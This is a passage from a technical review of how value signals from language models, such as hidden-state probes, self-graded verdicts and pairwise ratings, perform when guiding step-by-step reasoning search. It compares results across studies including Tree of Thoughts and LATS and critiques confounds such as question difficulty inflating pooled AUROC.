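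*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* uses this method, minimising the sum of the squared errors. The researchers chose it because a probe trained directly on the final reward can rely on fixed features of the question. The loss by itself doesn't prevent that. If the model solves a question half the time and the first step settles the outcome, the true values are 0.5 before that step and 1 or 0 after it, so the squared errors add up to 0.25. A probe that predicts 0.5 throughout makes no error until the outcome arrives, and its total is also 0.25. TD learning normally avoids this problem by treating the later prediction as a fixed target and adjusting only the earlier one. Even so, each probe must be tested to find out whether it has learned more than the question's difficulty.

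### A forecast before the first word

The value probe in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* is a two-layer network that reads the hidden state of a single layer. After training the probe, the researchers ranked its input coordinates by the size of their weights and removed the lowest-ranked ones. The AUROC stayed roughly level even with less than 1% of the coordinates left. The researchers call the remaining coordinates *value neurons*, by analogy with brain cells that respond to expected reward, and found them in Qwen, Llama and Phi models.

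The paper's main accuracy test reads the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model writes anything. Across four models and two benchmarks, the value neurons average an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length alone, 0.60 for a linear probe on the full hidden state, 0.52 for the model's stated confidence, and 0.48 for the probability of its first token. The lead over question length is small, and for the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, length predicts better on both benchmarks (0.77 against 0.71 on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems). The value-neuron figures also use whichever pruning ratio worked best. If the validation set was a fifth of MATH500, as the reported 80/20 split implies, each AUROC on that benchmark is based on 100 problems and has a standard error of about 0.05.

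A more basic problem for search is that all attempts at a question start from the same hidden state, so they all get the same score and the within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5. A forecast made at this point can help decide how much computation to use on a question, but it can't help choose a branch. At the end of the response, the AUROC is mostly above 0.8 for four models on Minerva Math, another set of mathematics problems. That figure could partly reflect an ability to tell good attempts from bad ones, but it also compares answers to different questions, and it is measured only after the answer has been written.

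The researchers also tested whether the model depends on these coordinates. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that solves 75.2% of MATH500, they set the top 1% of value neurons in one layer to zero. Accuracy fell to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates left it at 74.6% on average, and zeroing coordinates picked by a probe for next-token prediction left it at 76.4%. Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 also lowered scores on grade-school word problems (from 93.0% to 52.8%) and science questions (from 82.2% to 66.2%), while scores on two tests of factual recall changed by less than four points.

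These large effects show that the coordinates matter for reasoning, but they are weaker evidence that the model uses the coordinates as estimates of value. A coordinate that carried part of a calculation would also predict success, and zeroing it would also do harm. Recalling a fact also takes fewer tokens than reasoning, so damage has less time to build up. The researchers describe the evidence as preliminary and name two possible confounds: probes trained on different rollouts might pick different coordinates, and the chosen coordinates might overlap with those that have unusually large activations. In one control, zeroing coordinates picked for such activations did no harm on MATH500.

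A probe can guide a search whether or not the model uses what the probe reads. It matters more whether the probe stays valid when the policy changes. One test compared value neurons in a Qwen base model with those in two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning. With 1% of the coordinates kept in each model, the base model and either trained version shared 28 to 29% of their combined set, compared with 0.5% for random choices. Some of the information therefore seems to exist before reinforcement learning. The researchers still expect that probes may need retraining after a large policy change, because value depends on the policy.

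### Scoring steps in a guided search

The same paper describes a second probe, which scores individual steps. The researchers divided responses into paragraphs, ran rollouts from each boundary, and trained the probe to predict how much each paragraph changed the estimated value, which is an estimate of the step's advantage. They call the important coordinates *dopamine neurons*, after the brain cells that signal unexpected reward. The step probe takes little compute to run, but producing its training labels requires the same kind of rollouts as a Math-Shepherd PRM.

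The researchers trained and tested the probe only on paragraphs that changed the estimated value by more than 0.3. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between predicted and estimated changes averaged 0.28 over all layers, compared with 0.15 when the threshold was 0.1. Noise in the rollouts probably explains part of that drop, since small changes are hard to estimate, but a search has to rank whatever steps the policy proposes, including those that change the value only a little. In training, the researchers also normalised each coordinate by its mean and spread over the whole response, including paragraphs after the one being scored. Those paragraphs don't exist yet in a live search, so the probe's input would differ from its input in training.

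In the search test on MATH500, the model wrote four candidates at every paragraph boundary, and the program kept the highest-scoring one and continued from there. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The average includes a third model.

| Method | Qwen-2.5-14B, RL-trained | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Average of three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step probe | 82.7 | 54.6 | 72.3 |
| P(True) | 76.0 | 47.2 | 67.3 |
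| Lowest token log probability | 76.0 | 48.6 | 66.2 |
| Random choice | 74.8 | 46.3 | 66.1 |
| Majority vote on final answers | 76.0 | 54.2 | 65.0 |
| Mean token log probability | 78.7 | 41.7 | 64.2 |
| Log-ratio score | 74.8 | 45.8 | 63.5 |
| Greedy decoding | 67.0 | 47.3 | 61.3 |

The step probe beat random choice among four candidates by 6.2 points on average. P(True), where the model judges its own candidates, beat it by only 1.2 points, and the log-ratio score did worse than random. In principle this comparison is much better evidence than the AUROCs above, because the four candidates always continue the same solution.

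The reliability of the margin depends on the data split, which the paper leaves unclear. The researchers trained the probes on MATH500 with an 80/20 split and then reported search accuracy on MATH500. They don't state that the search used only the held-out fifth, or which data they used to choose the "optimal layer". If the search covered all 500 problems, the probe had been trained on rollouts from most of them. If it covered only the 100 held-out problems, each model's accuracy has a standard error of about four points, which makes a five-point lead over P(True) much less certain. The baselines also look odd, because majority vote scored 64.8% for one of the three models while random choice scored 77.3%. Choosing at random among sampled continuations is the same as ordinary sampling, and a majority vote usually improves on that.

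The researchers also took the probe trained on MATH500 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used it, without retraining, to guide the same model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The search solved 94.4%, compared with 90.7% for both random choice and greedy decoding and 92.8% for the log-ratio score. The gain is smaller than on MATH500, but the evidence is cleaner because testing on new data avoids the overlap. This comparison did not include P(True) or majority voting, so the evidence that the probe beats them comes only from MATH500.

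### Copying the most promising prefixes

*Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a hidden-state scorer in a larger search. Its program, Gambit, runs a fixed number of solutions in parallel and splits each into steps at blank lines. At the end of each step, a small scorer computes a score from the last layer's hidden state. Gambit ranks each solution by the average of its step scores so far. At regular intervals, it stops the lowest-ranked solutions and replaces them with new continuations of the highest-ranked ones. Once the solutions finish, it takes a score-weighted vote among their answers.

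Early scores are noisy, so the program can't branch from a solution until that solution reaches a minimum length. Averaging the scores also reduces noise, but it makes the ranking slow to reflect a new mistake late in a long solution.

One example suggests how much choosing a good prefix can help. On a hard problem from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, independent solutions succeeded 6.2% of the time. Yang and colleagues paused 64 solutions midway, picked the prefix with the highest score, and sampled 64 continuations from it, of which 87.5% were right. On another problem the same procedure raised accuracy from 1.6% to 39.1%. Luck is unlikely to explain the first result, because the average value of the paused prefixes has to be about 0.062, the overall success rate, so at most about 7% of them could have had a value as high as 0.875. Difficulty can't explain it, since all 64 prefixes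 belong to one problem. But both examples were chosen to illustrate the method, so they don't show how often the top-ranked prefix is a dead end, and the researchers warn against committing to a single prefix.

On whole benchmarks the gains are smaller. With the same hardware, Gambit scored up to 6.7 points higher on HMMT 2024, another mathematics competition, and 3.3 points higher on AIME 2025 than methods that stop weak solutions without replacing them. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so 3.3 points is one more problem solved. Gambit also used up to 68.5% fewer tokens than independent sampling. Gambit uses a scorer from STEP, one of the rival methods, so a comparison with STEP mainly tests the copying of good prefixes and provides less evidence about the scorer's accuracy.

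### Hard problems or bad attempts?

Most probe studies report a pooled AUROC, which compares successes and failures from all problems together. It is a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{pooled}}=w\,A_{\text{within}}+(1-w)\,A_{\text{across}}$$

where $w$ is the share of success–failure pairs that come from the same problem. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, measured this share for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by issuing commands and reading the results. It was below 0.07% in their main collections of runs and at most 0.16% in a further benchmark, so the pooled figure reveals almost nothing about telling attempts at one task apart. In one collection of 80,036 runs, a score that gave each run the failure rate for its combination of task and model reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945,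 without using anything from the run itself. Within a task that score is worth exactly 0.5.

They then trained linear probes on two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, each of which had made ten attempts at 500 software-repair tasks. The probes read hidden states at four layers after one, three, five and ten turns. Their within-task AUROC averaged 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. The Laguna test could rule out a value of about 0.554 or more, but not a weaker signal. Probes did recover the length of the run almost perfectly, and they could identify which software project the task came from. A predictor based on length alone beat the best Laguna probe in pooled AUROC by 0.03 to 0.09 at all four points, but was no better than chance within a task.

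Some signal appears later in a run, at least for weaker agents. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used features of the agents' visible behavior instead of hidden states, and found that within-task AUROC rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten for agents built on Llama 3 models. In a different collection covering 17 models, within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model but 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The models differ in more than strength, so this is only a correlation. If it also holds for hidden states, probes will help least with the strongest models, which are the ones people most want to use.

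The researchers also replayed recorded runs to see when it helps to abandon one that looks bad. On the Laguna runs, it helped only if the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. That threshold doesn't carry over to beam search. An agent can let a run continue, but beam search must discard some candidates every round, and the alternative to using a weak score is choosing at random.

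The same confound affects single answers. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues describe a 2026 paper by Yigit Utku Bulut in which a hidden-state probe for reasoning problems looked strong in tests that pooled different problems but fell to near chance when comparing attempts at the same problem. After seeing the results, Bulut added another probe, centred on each problem, which recovered a modest signal late in the answers.

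*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times per token. It had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown, given some facts and rules. A linear probe read the hidden states over the question and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only responses that had not yet stated an answer. In an earlier version of the test, which read up to the final-answer line, 56% of the responses had already stated the correct conclusion, so the probe could have been checking an answer instead of predicting one. The same concern applies to any AUROC measured at the end of a response.

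On the first set of questions, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for token confidence. Kirin then tried 1,164 harder questions and gave the baseline six facts about each, such as its length and the number of proof steps it needs. The baseline reached 0.681 and the hidden states 0.683, so neither was clearly better. Together they reached 0.734, but the 95% interval for the gain over the baseline includes zero, running from −0.006 to 0.109.

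The results were clearer when the probe compared responses to the same question. Given one right and one wrong response, it scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs, with a 95% interval of 64% to 83%. It did so in 71% of all 237 such pairs when every response was scored by a probe that had not trained on its question. Question difficulty can't explain this result, since it is the same for both responses in a pair. Haste might explain it, because the probe was right in 76% of the pairs where the wrong response committed to an answer first, but in only 52% of the rest. A simple classifier based on word frequencies did as well on the same tokens, so the information isn't unique to hidden states. The probe ranked 53% of the pairs correctly on GSM8K and 57% on a sibling model, both compatible with chance.

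Kirin also tried the probe in a simple search on 180 of the harder logic questions. The model started six answers to each question. The search used the probe to select two of them after 80 tokens, then to choose between those two once they were complete. This solved 45.6% of the questions and did better than 95% of random prunings. Without pruning, using the same probe to choose among three complete answers solved 40.6%, and choosing among four solved 42.2%. The pruned search's advantage over both is too uncertain to count as established, and it used slightly more tokens than completing three answers.

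Probes do much better when the answers are supplied rather than generated by the model. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) uses TruthfulQA, which provides both right and wrong answers to each question, so a probe gains nothing by recognising which questions are hard. It reports an AUROC of 0.90 and finds that, across nine models, the signal separating right answers from wrong ones occupies only three to eight dimensions of the hidden state. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) apply a similar design to programming, contrasting the hidden states for correct and incorrect code for the same task. The TruthfulQA result is limited as evidence about search because the model didn't write the answers. The wrong ones are often popular misconceptions, which may have been debunked many times in the model's training data. In a search, the policy generates every candidate itself, so even the wrong ones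 are plausible by its own estimate.

### Failures that can still be rescued

A probe can predict wrong answers well and still rank failing solutions badly for search. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) ran rollouts from many points along failed solutions by Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Some solutions failed because the problem was beyond the model from the start. Others could have succeeded until one step ruined them. The rest were near misses, where the model could still reach a correct answer from every point tested.

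A value score should rank near misses above ruined solutions. The researchers' main probe, trained on whether the final answer was right, did the reverse. At the last step, the 8-billion-parameter model's probe scored a ruined solution higher than a near miss in 76% of pairs. It rated 81% of the ruined solutions as more likely right than wrong, compared with 47% of the near misses. The gap in these error rates was still 12.5 points after controlling for problem difficulty, solution length and two other variables. Yet the probe's pooled AUROC was a respectable 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 from eleven text features, such as how often the model backtracks.

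A second probe on the same hidden states was trained on rollout success rates for the failed solutions, and it scored ruined solutions higher in only 40% of pairs. This suggests that labels closer to value produce a more useful score, although other differences in how the two probes were trained may explain part of the result.

Subhnil and colleagues also tested whether a probe can find the step that ruined a solution. No single probe they tested did better than a rule that guesses a late step from the solution's length alone. At 4 billion parameters, a probe trained specifically to find the step failed to beat the rule in any of ten runs. At 8 billion, a probe trained on rollout success rates did worse than the rule in all five runs. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* reports that a single coordinate dips exactly where the reasoning goes wrong, but supports this with only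 a few plotted examples. However, finding one bad step in a long solution is a different task from ranking four candidates for the next paragraph. Which step counts as the ruinous one also depends on what the model writes afterwards, so even a perfect reading of the text so far could not always identify it.

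## Judgment tests: asking the model to grade its own partial work

Asking the model for a verdict is the easiest way to get a value signal from it because, unlike a probe, this needs no training data or access to the model's activations. Most tests of such verdicts use finished work, where correctness is easy to establish. The results depend on how the question is worded and, even more, on whether the model works through a candidate before judging it.

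### Four ways to ask

Suppose a search program has to score state A2 of the sum problem, which contains the miscount "There are 34 multiples of 3." The program could show the model the problem and the partial solution and ask for any of these:

- P(True): "Is this solution correct?", where the score is the probability the model gives to "yes".
- A stated percentage: "How likely is this solution to be correct, from 0 to 100?"
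- A rating: "Rate this solution from 1 to 10."
- A choice: "Which is better, A2 or B1?"

P(True) takes a single token and rarely produces ties. Percentages and ratings produce many ties because models tend to repeat a few high numbers. Choosing between two candidates doesn't require a common scale, but sixteen candidates make 120 pairs, so comparing them all takes a lot of compute.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They asked models with up to 52 billion parameters whether a proposed answer was (A) true or (B) false. The questions covered trivia, arithmetic, word problems and programming. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than answers overall, and the advantage grew with model size.

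Without examples in the prompt, however, most scores were near 0.5 and calibration was poor. Adding examples mainly improved calibration and had less effect on AUROC, so this helps little in a search that only ranks candidates. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also improved its judgments of short answers. The gain was smaller for word problems and code, where the model has to judge a long piece of reasoning or a program.

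### Different wordings, different rankings

A model's reported confidence can depend on how we ask for it. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and for a decision to answer or pass. In the last format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass counted as zero. If a model had one stable level of confidence in each answer, the three formats should largely agree, but the rank correlations between them were only 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07.

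The models' stated confidence scores were almost useless for ranking, because 13,121 of 15,000 were 90 or higher. They also conflicted with the models' decisions. Under the scoring rule, answering scores better on average than passing when the chance of being right is above two thirds, yet the models passed in 27% of the cases where they stated 90 or more.

Good calibration can hide a model's weakness at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, as it did for the yes-or-no verdicts that Taubenfeld and colleagues tested. On 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues found an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.037 for stated confidence and 0.070 for agreement among ten sampled answers. But agreement was twice as good at separating questions the model got right from those it got wrong. Stated confidence looked well calibrated largely because it stayed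 close to the models' average accuracy of 28%.

Wording affects token probabilities too. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on short factual questions. An answer's average token probability predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.568 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.757 when it followed the prompt that had produced it. Stated confidence scored 0.702, so the better signal depended on the text before the answer. A search program usually reads an answer's token probabilities after the prompt that produced it, which is the more favourable case.

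Kim and Kang also gave the models answers to rate, which allows a comparison between right and wrong answers to the same question. On average, the right answer received only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from another model. It scored higher in 32% of pairs, the same in 46%, and lower in 22%. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.55, far below the 0.702 for answers to different questions. Wording sometimes mattered more than correctness, since two correct forms of the same trivia answer differed by 0.114. These models gave their confidence without reasoning first, and the planning studies suggest that reasoning first makes a large difference.

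### Plans that a program can check

Planning puzzles allow an exact test because a program can run a plan and check whether it reaches the goal. In Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle, a hand moves blocks one at a time until they form the required stacks.

*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 wrote a plan, then checked it in response to a separate prompt, and repeated this until it approved a plan or reached the limit of 15 rounds. An exact checker called VAL then determined whether the last plan was valid. GPT-4 judged 61 of the 100 plans correctly. It approved 54 of the 55 valid plans, but also 38 of the 45 invalid ones.

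The design makes GPT-4's checking look worse than it was. Whenever GPT-4 correctly rejected a bad plan, it wrote another, and the rejected plan was not counted. An invalid plan could be counted only if GPT-4 approved it or ran out of rounds. The loop solved 55 problems, compared with 40 for a single attempt, though some of that gain may come from having more attempts. With VAL as the checker, the loop solved 88.

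In a later study, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) separated three abilities: judging whether a solution is right, explaining what is wrong with it, and using the explanation. To test judgment alone, they asked GPT-4 to judge prepared solutions. The tasks were Blocksworld, a "Mystery" version of Blocksworld with obscure names for the same actions, the Game of 24 (combine four numbers to make 24) and graph colouring (colour a network so that no neighbours match). The last column of the table averages the share of valid solutions accepted and the share of invalid ones rejected, which is the AUROC of a yes-or-no verdict.

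| Task | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions accepted | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 79.3% | 10.4% | 0.84 |
| Blocksworld | 84.5% | 18.6% | 0.83 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 2.9% | 0.5% | 0.51 |
| Graph colouring | 4.2% | 6.5% | 0.49 |

In the last two tasks, GPT-4 rejected nearly everything. Its accuracy on graph colouring was 72.4%, lower than the 76.4% it would have scored by rejecting every solution. The Blocksworld AUROC may be too high, because the two acceptance rates imply an overall accuracy of 82.4%, while Stechly and colleagues report 71.8%. Replies without a clear verdict could explain the difference.

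GPT-4's explanations were also unreliable. On graph colouring, its criticisms cited connections that didn't exist. Given expressions that equal 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but marked only 79.1% as correct, so it sometimes got the arithmetic right but still rejected the expression.

Explaining why an answer was wrong mattered less than judging whether it was right. On Blocksworld, feedback from an exact checker that named the first error raised success to 87%, from 60% when the feedback said only that the plan was wrong. On the other three tasks, naming the error made almost no difference. For those tasks, asking GPT-4 the same question up to 25 times without feedback and using the checker to pick a correct answer worked better than any kind of feedback. This suits step-by-step search, which needs a score for each candidate but no explanation.

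The checking prompt accounts for at least part of the poor results. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) ran a similar loop with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024. Their prompt included the formal rules of the puzzle and told the model to take each action in turn, check whether the rules allow it, and write down the resulting state. On Blocksworld with three to five blocks, success rose from 49.8% to 85.5%. A majority vote among five checks raised it to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% reached with an exact checker.

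A later experiment tested simpler prompts on problems with three to seven blocks, where the first plan was right about 56% of the time. The full prompt raised success to 79.5%. Removing the rules lowered that to 74.4%, and removing the numbered instructions as well lowered it to 64.0%. With only a general request to verify the plan, success was 57.5%, barely better than the first plan alone. With the fuller prompts, most of the remaining errors came from the model approving invalid plans.

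An accurate judgment thus required the model to redo the work step by step. That takes hundreds of tokens or more per candidate, whereas P(True) takes one. Anyone designing a search that scores dozens of states per problem has to choose between the two methods, and results for one are weak evidence of how well the other works.

### Reasoning models as judges

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before answering, so they can do this kind of checking without detailed instructions. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) asked two models whether plans from PlanBench, a planning benchmark, were valid. GPT-4o was right 80.4% of the time and GPT-5 99.6%, even at low reasoning effort. The plans came from the benchmark, so this doesn't test GPT-5 on its own mistakes. It does show that the GPT-4 results reflect an earlier generation of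 models rather than a lasting limit on what language models can check.

Judges are less consistent when the plan and the correct solution are both in ordinary prose. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, had GPT-5-mini grade the same GPT-5.4 plans against reference answers three times. On a meeting-scheduling task, the measured success rate varied by 12 percentage points between gradings, so at least 12% of the verdicts changed. The average variation over seven tasks was 6.8 points. A judge that gives inconsistent verdicts on finished plans, even with reference answers, would also add noise to a search, although repeated votes can reduce that noise.

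Finding the first wrong step is harder than giving an overall verdict. *GPRM* (2026) reports an average F1 of 61.9 for GPT-4o on ProcessBench. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) defines this score as the harmonic mean of two rates: the share of correct solutions the judge passes and the share of first errors it locates. A judge that passed 90% of correct solutions but located only 47% of first errors would score about the same as GPT-4o.

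Models from 2026 still struggle with the equivalent task in long agent runs. *CatchBench* (2026) asked eleven language-model judges to name the decisive mistake in each failed run. GPT-5.5 named the right step 45% of the time, compared with 21% for the best method that used only the structure of the run. The newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored 45% to 50% in repeated tests. The judges saw at most 1,500 characters of each step, which may have hidden some of the evidence. Which step is decisive also depends on what happened later, as it did for the ruined solutions that Subhnil and colleagues studied with probes. A search needs to notice when a candidate has just made a mistake, rather than find the decisive one in a failed run, but these results suggest that even strong models often miss such mistakes.

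### Rating one at a time or in pairs

A search always has several candidates, so the model can judge them side by side. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps. The model wrote up to 16 complete answers to each problem and then graded them. In one version, it rated each answer separately from 1 to 10, and the program kept the highest-rated one. In the other, it saw two answers at a time and rated both on the same scale.

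The program turns the paired ratings into a score for each answer $i$:

$$\mu_i=\frac{\sum_j w_{ij}v_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}},\qquad w_{ij}=\max\left(\frac{|r_i-r_j|}{9},\tau\right)$$

Here $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the two ratings, and $v_{ij}$ is 1 if answer $i$ wins, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it loses. The weight $w_{ij}$ makes clear wins count more than narrow ones, and $\tau$ is a small minimum weight. If an answer beats one opponent 9 to 3 and loses to another 6 to 7, the weights are 0.67 and 0.11, and its score is 0.86. To avoid comparing all 120 pairs, the program first compares each answer with a few others and then compares answers with similar scores.

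Pairwise grading did better on programming, mathematics and software repair. On CodeContests, which contains competitive programming problems, accuracy rose from 66.1% to 73.3% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 39.4% to 46.1% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The gains on HMMT were 10.0 and 6.7 points, or only three and two problems out of 30. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight candidate patches for each of 300 software issues from SWE-bench Lite. Always taking the first patch solved 26.3% of the issues, separate ratings solved 28.3%, and pairwise grading solved 33.3%.

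Pairwise grading can use more model calls than separate ratings, so Singh and colleagues also compared the two methods at equal budgets. With 64 calls for writing and grading together, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 33% on the programming benchmarks with separate ratings and 45% with pairwise grading.

Ties explain part of the difference. On one problem, only four of the 16 answers were right, but the model gave 12 answers the maximum rating of 10, and the program picked a solution that was too slow. When the model compared answers directly, it preferred a faster algorithm. On another problem, the model rated the only correct answer 8 and a wrong one 10, yet the correct answer won every pairwise comparison that carried weight.

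These results are good evidence that models can tell good attempts from bad ones, because every comparison is between answers to the same problem. They also suggest that models do poorly at rating answers one at a time partly because this is a poor way of asking. Comparison can still be difficult, especially where no program can check the result. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose between paired AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' labels on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

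### Judging its own mistakes

The evidence points to a narrower problem with self-grading than a model favouring its own work. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could judge smaller models' answers more easily than their own. They suggest that a model's own answers are harder to classify because they lie close to the boundary between what it considers right and wrong, but say overconfidence could also explain the result.

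Kim and Kang measured the bias more directly. On questions a model had got wrong, its confidence in its own wrong answer was 0.044 higher than in another model's wrong answer, and about the same as in the correct one. The prompt didn't reveal who had written the answer, so the model may have favoured the answer it would have given anyway, without recognising its own writing.

A general bias toward its own work would not affect the search, because the same policy writes every candidate and they would all receive the same bonus. Failing to catch its own particular mistakes is a more serious problem. If a policy writes "There are 34 multiples of 3" because it assigns that count a high probability, it is likely to judge the count correct when it grades the step. Counting again could expose the error, but the policy can't do that work in a one-token verdict.

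### Fragments and finished answers

The evidence that partial solutions are harder to grade than complete ones is indirect, because none of these studies compares a model's grade for a partial solution with the success rate of rollouts that continue from it.

In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2027) asked models for their confidence before and after answering. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.61 before the answer to 0.77 afterwards. For five open models it rose only from 0.59 to 0.62, and on logical reasoning the two closed models had a higher AUROC before answering. The comparison covers only attempts with no steps written or all of them, and it pools different questions. Still, the mathematics result fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that the evidence separating right from wrong attempts appears mostly near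 the end.

Later steps can also show whether an earlier one was useful. *GPRM* describes a grader that checks whether a step is valid in itself, whether it serves the goal, and whether later steps make reasonable use of it. To grade a new step during a search, the program must first extend it into a complete solution. This gives the grader more evidence, but each score then takes as much computation as a rollout plus the grading.

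The question put to the model also has to change, because a fragment can be correct so far and still be unlikely to succeed, like B1 in the sum problem. In Blocksworld, an extreme case, every legal move can be undone, so any sequence of legal moves is correct so far and can still lead to the goal. A perfect judge of correctness would accept all such fragments, so the search couldn't use its judgments to choose between them. To grade a fragment for search, the model has to predict whether it will solve the problem from there, including whether it will notice and fix its own mistakes.

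## Search experiments with untrained self-scores

Sampling more solutions usually raises accuracy by itself, so a search can beat a single attempt even if its score doesn't help. A fair test compares the search with a majority vote that uses the same amount of computation, or runs the same search with and without the score. Some well-known experiments also used feedback on whether finished answers were correct, so the model didn't do all of the judging itself.

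### Tree of Thoughts on the Game of 24

In the Game of 24, the arithmetic puzzle from the judgment tests, one solution for 4, 9, 10 and 13 is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). Yao and colleagues used the game in *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), which made search guided by stated judgments popular. Their program works in three rounds, with one arithmetic operation per round:

1. GPT-4 proposes several operations. It might suggest 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10, or 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13.
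2. GPT-4 labels each new state "sure", "likely" or "impossible", according to whether the remaining numbers can still make 24. The program asks three times per state.
3. The program keeps the five best states and starts the next round from them.

A good judge would call the state with 10, 13 and 13 "impossible", because no combination of those numbers gives 24. *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (2023) describes the same setup, in which one model acts as both proposer and evaluator.

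GPT-4 solved 74% of the games with this search, compared with 4% when it wrote out a single chain of thought. The test set was 100 fairly hard games, numbers 901 to 1,000 in a list of 1,362 ordered by difficulty. The search used a lot of compute. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), it made roughly 280 model calls per game, four for each of the about 70 states it visited.

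Extra sampling explains only part of the gain. Yao and colleagues sampled 100 chains of thought per game, using a similar number of tokens. At least one chain was right in 49% of games, so picking the best answer with a perfect judge would have solved no more than that. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) also found that voting among chains of thought did much worse than tree search. The judgments therefore probably helped, although writing one operation at a time may have helped too.

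Game of 24 is unusually well suited to self-assessment. When two numbers are left, they can be combined in only six ways, so the model can judge the state by trying them all. Stechly and colleagues also found that GPT-4 was far better at judging finished Game of 24 solutions than at judging graph colourings.

### Multiplying a verdict by a probability

Xie and colleagues combined two of the model's own signals in *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning* (2023). Their beam search scores a partial solution with steps $s_1,\dots,s_t$ by

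$$E(s_{1:t})=\prod_{i=1}^{t}P(s_i\mid s_{<i})^{\lambda}\,C(s_i)^{1-\lambda}$$

where $P$ is the probability with which the model writes the step, $C$ is the probability it gives to "correct" when asked about the step, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Suppose one candidate has $P = 0.3$ and $C = 0.9$, and another has $P = 0.5$ and $C = 0.4$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ they score 0.52 and 0.45, so the search prefers the less probable step that the model believes to be correct. With $\lambda = 1$ the order reverses.

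With Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, the method beat the corresponding baselines by 5 to 10 points on three benchmarks of arithmetic, algebra and commonsense reasoning. Because the method mixes two signals, we can't tell from these gains alone which signal caused them.

### Tree search with feedback from outside

*Reasoning via planning* (RAP), which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses Monte Carlo tree search. The model proposes steps and also predicts the state that each step would lead to, so the search can look ahead without acting in the world. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, replaced those predictions with real actions, such as looking up a Wikipedia article, and reran RAP for comparison. Their method, LATS, gives a new state the value

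$$V(s)=\lambda\,\mathrm{LM}(s)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{SC}(s).$$

$\mathrm{LM}(s)$ is a score that the model writes after reasoning about the state, and $\mathrm{SC}(s)$ is higher when the model proposes the same action repeatedly. After a failed attempt, the model also writes a note on what went wrong, which the program adds to later prompts.

The most detailed results are for GPT-3.5 on 100 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one article. LATS sampled five actions at a time and made up to 50 attempts. It answered 63% of the questions correctly, compared with 54% for RAP using the same tools. Tree of Thoughts with those tools scored 39% in one of the paper's tables and 49% in another. Taking the best of 250 ordinary attempts gave 42%, and a vote among 250 chains of thought gave 40%.

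These figures reflect outside feedback as well as self-assessment. After every answer, the environment showed whether the answer was correct, and LATS stopped as soon as it succeeded. RAP and Tree of Thoughts had the same feedback. Without tools, LATS scored 62%, RAP 60% and Tree of Thoughts 55%, compared with 38% for a vote among 50 chains, which had no such feedback.

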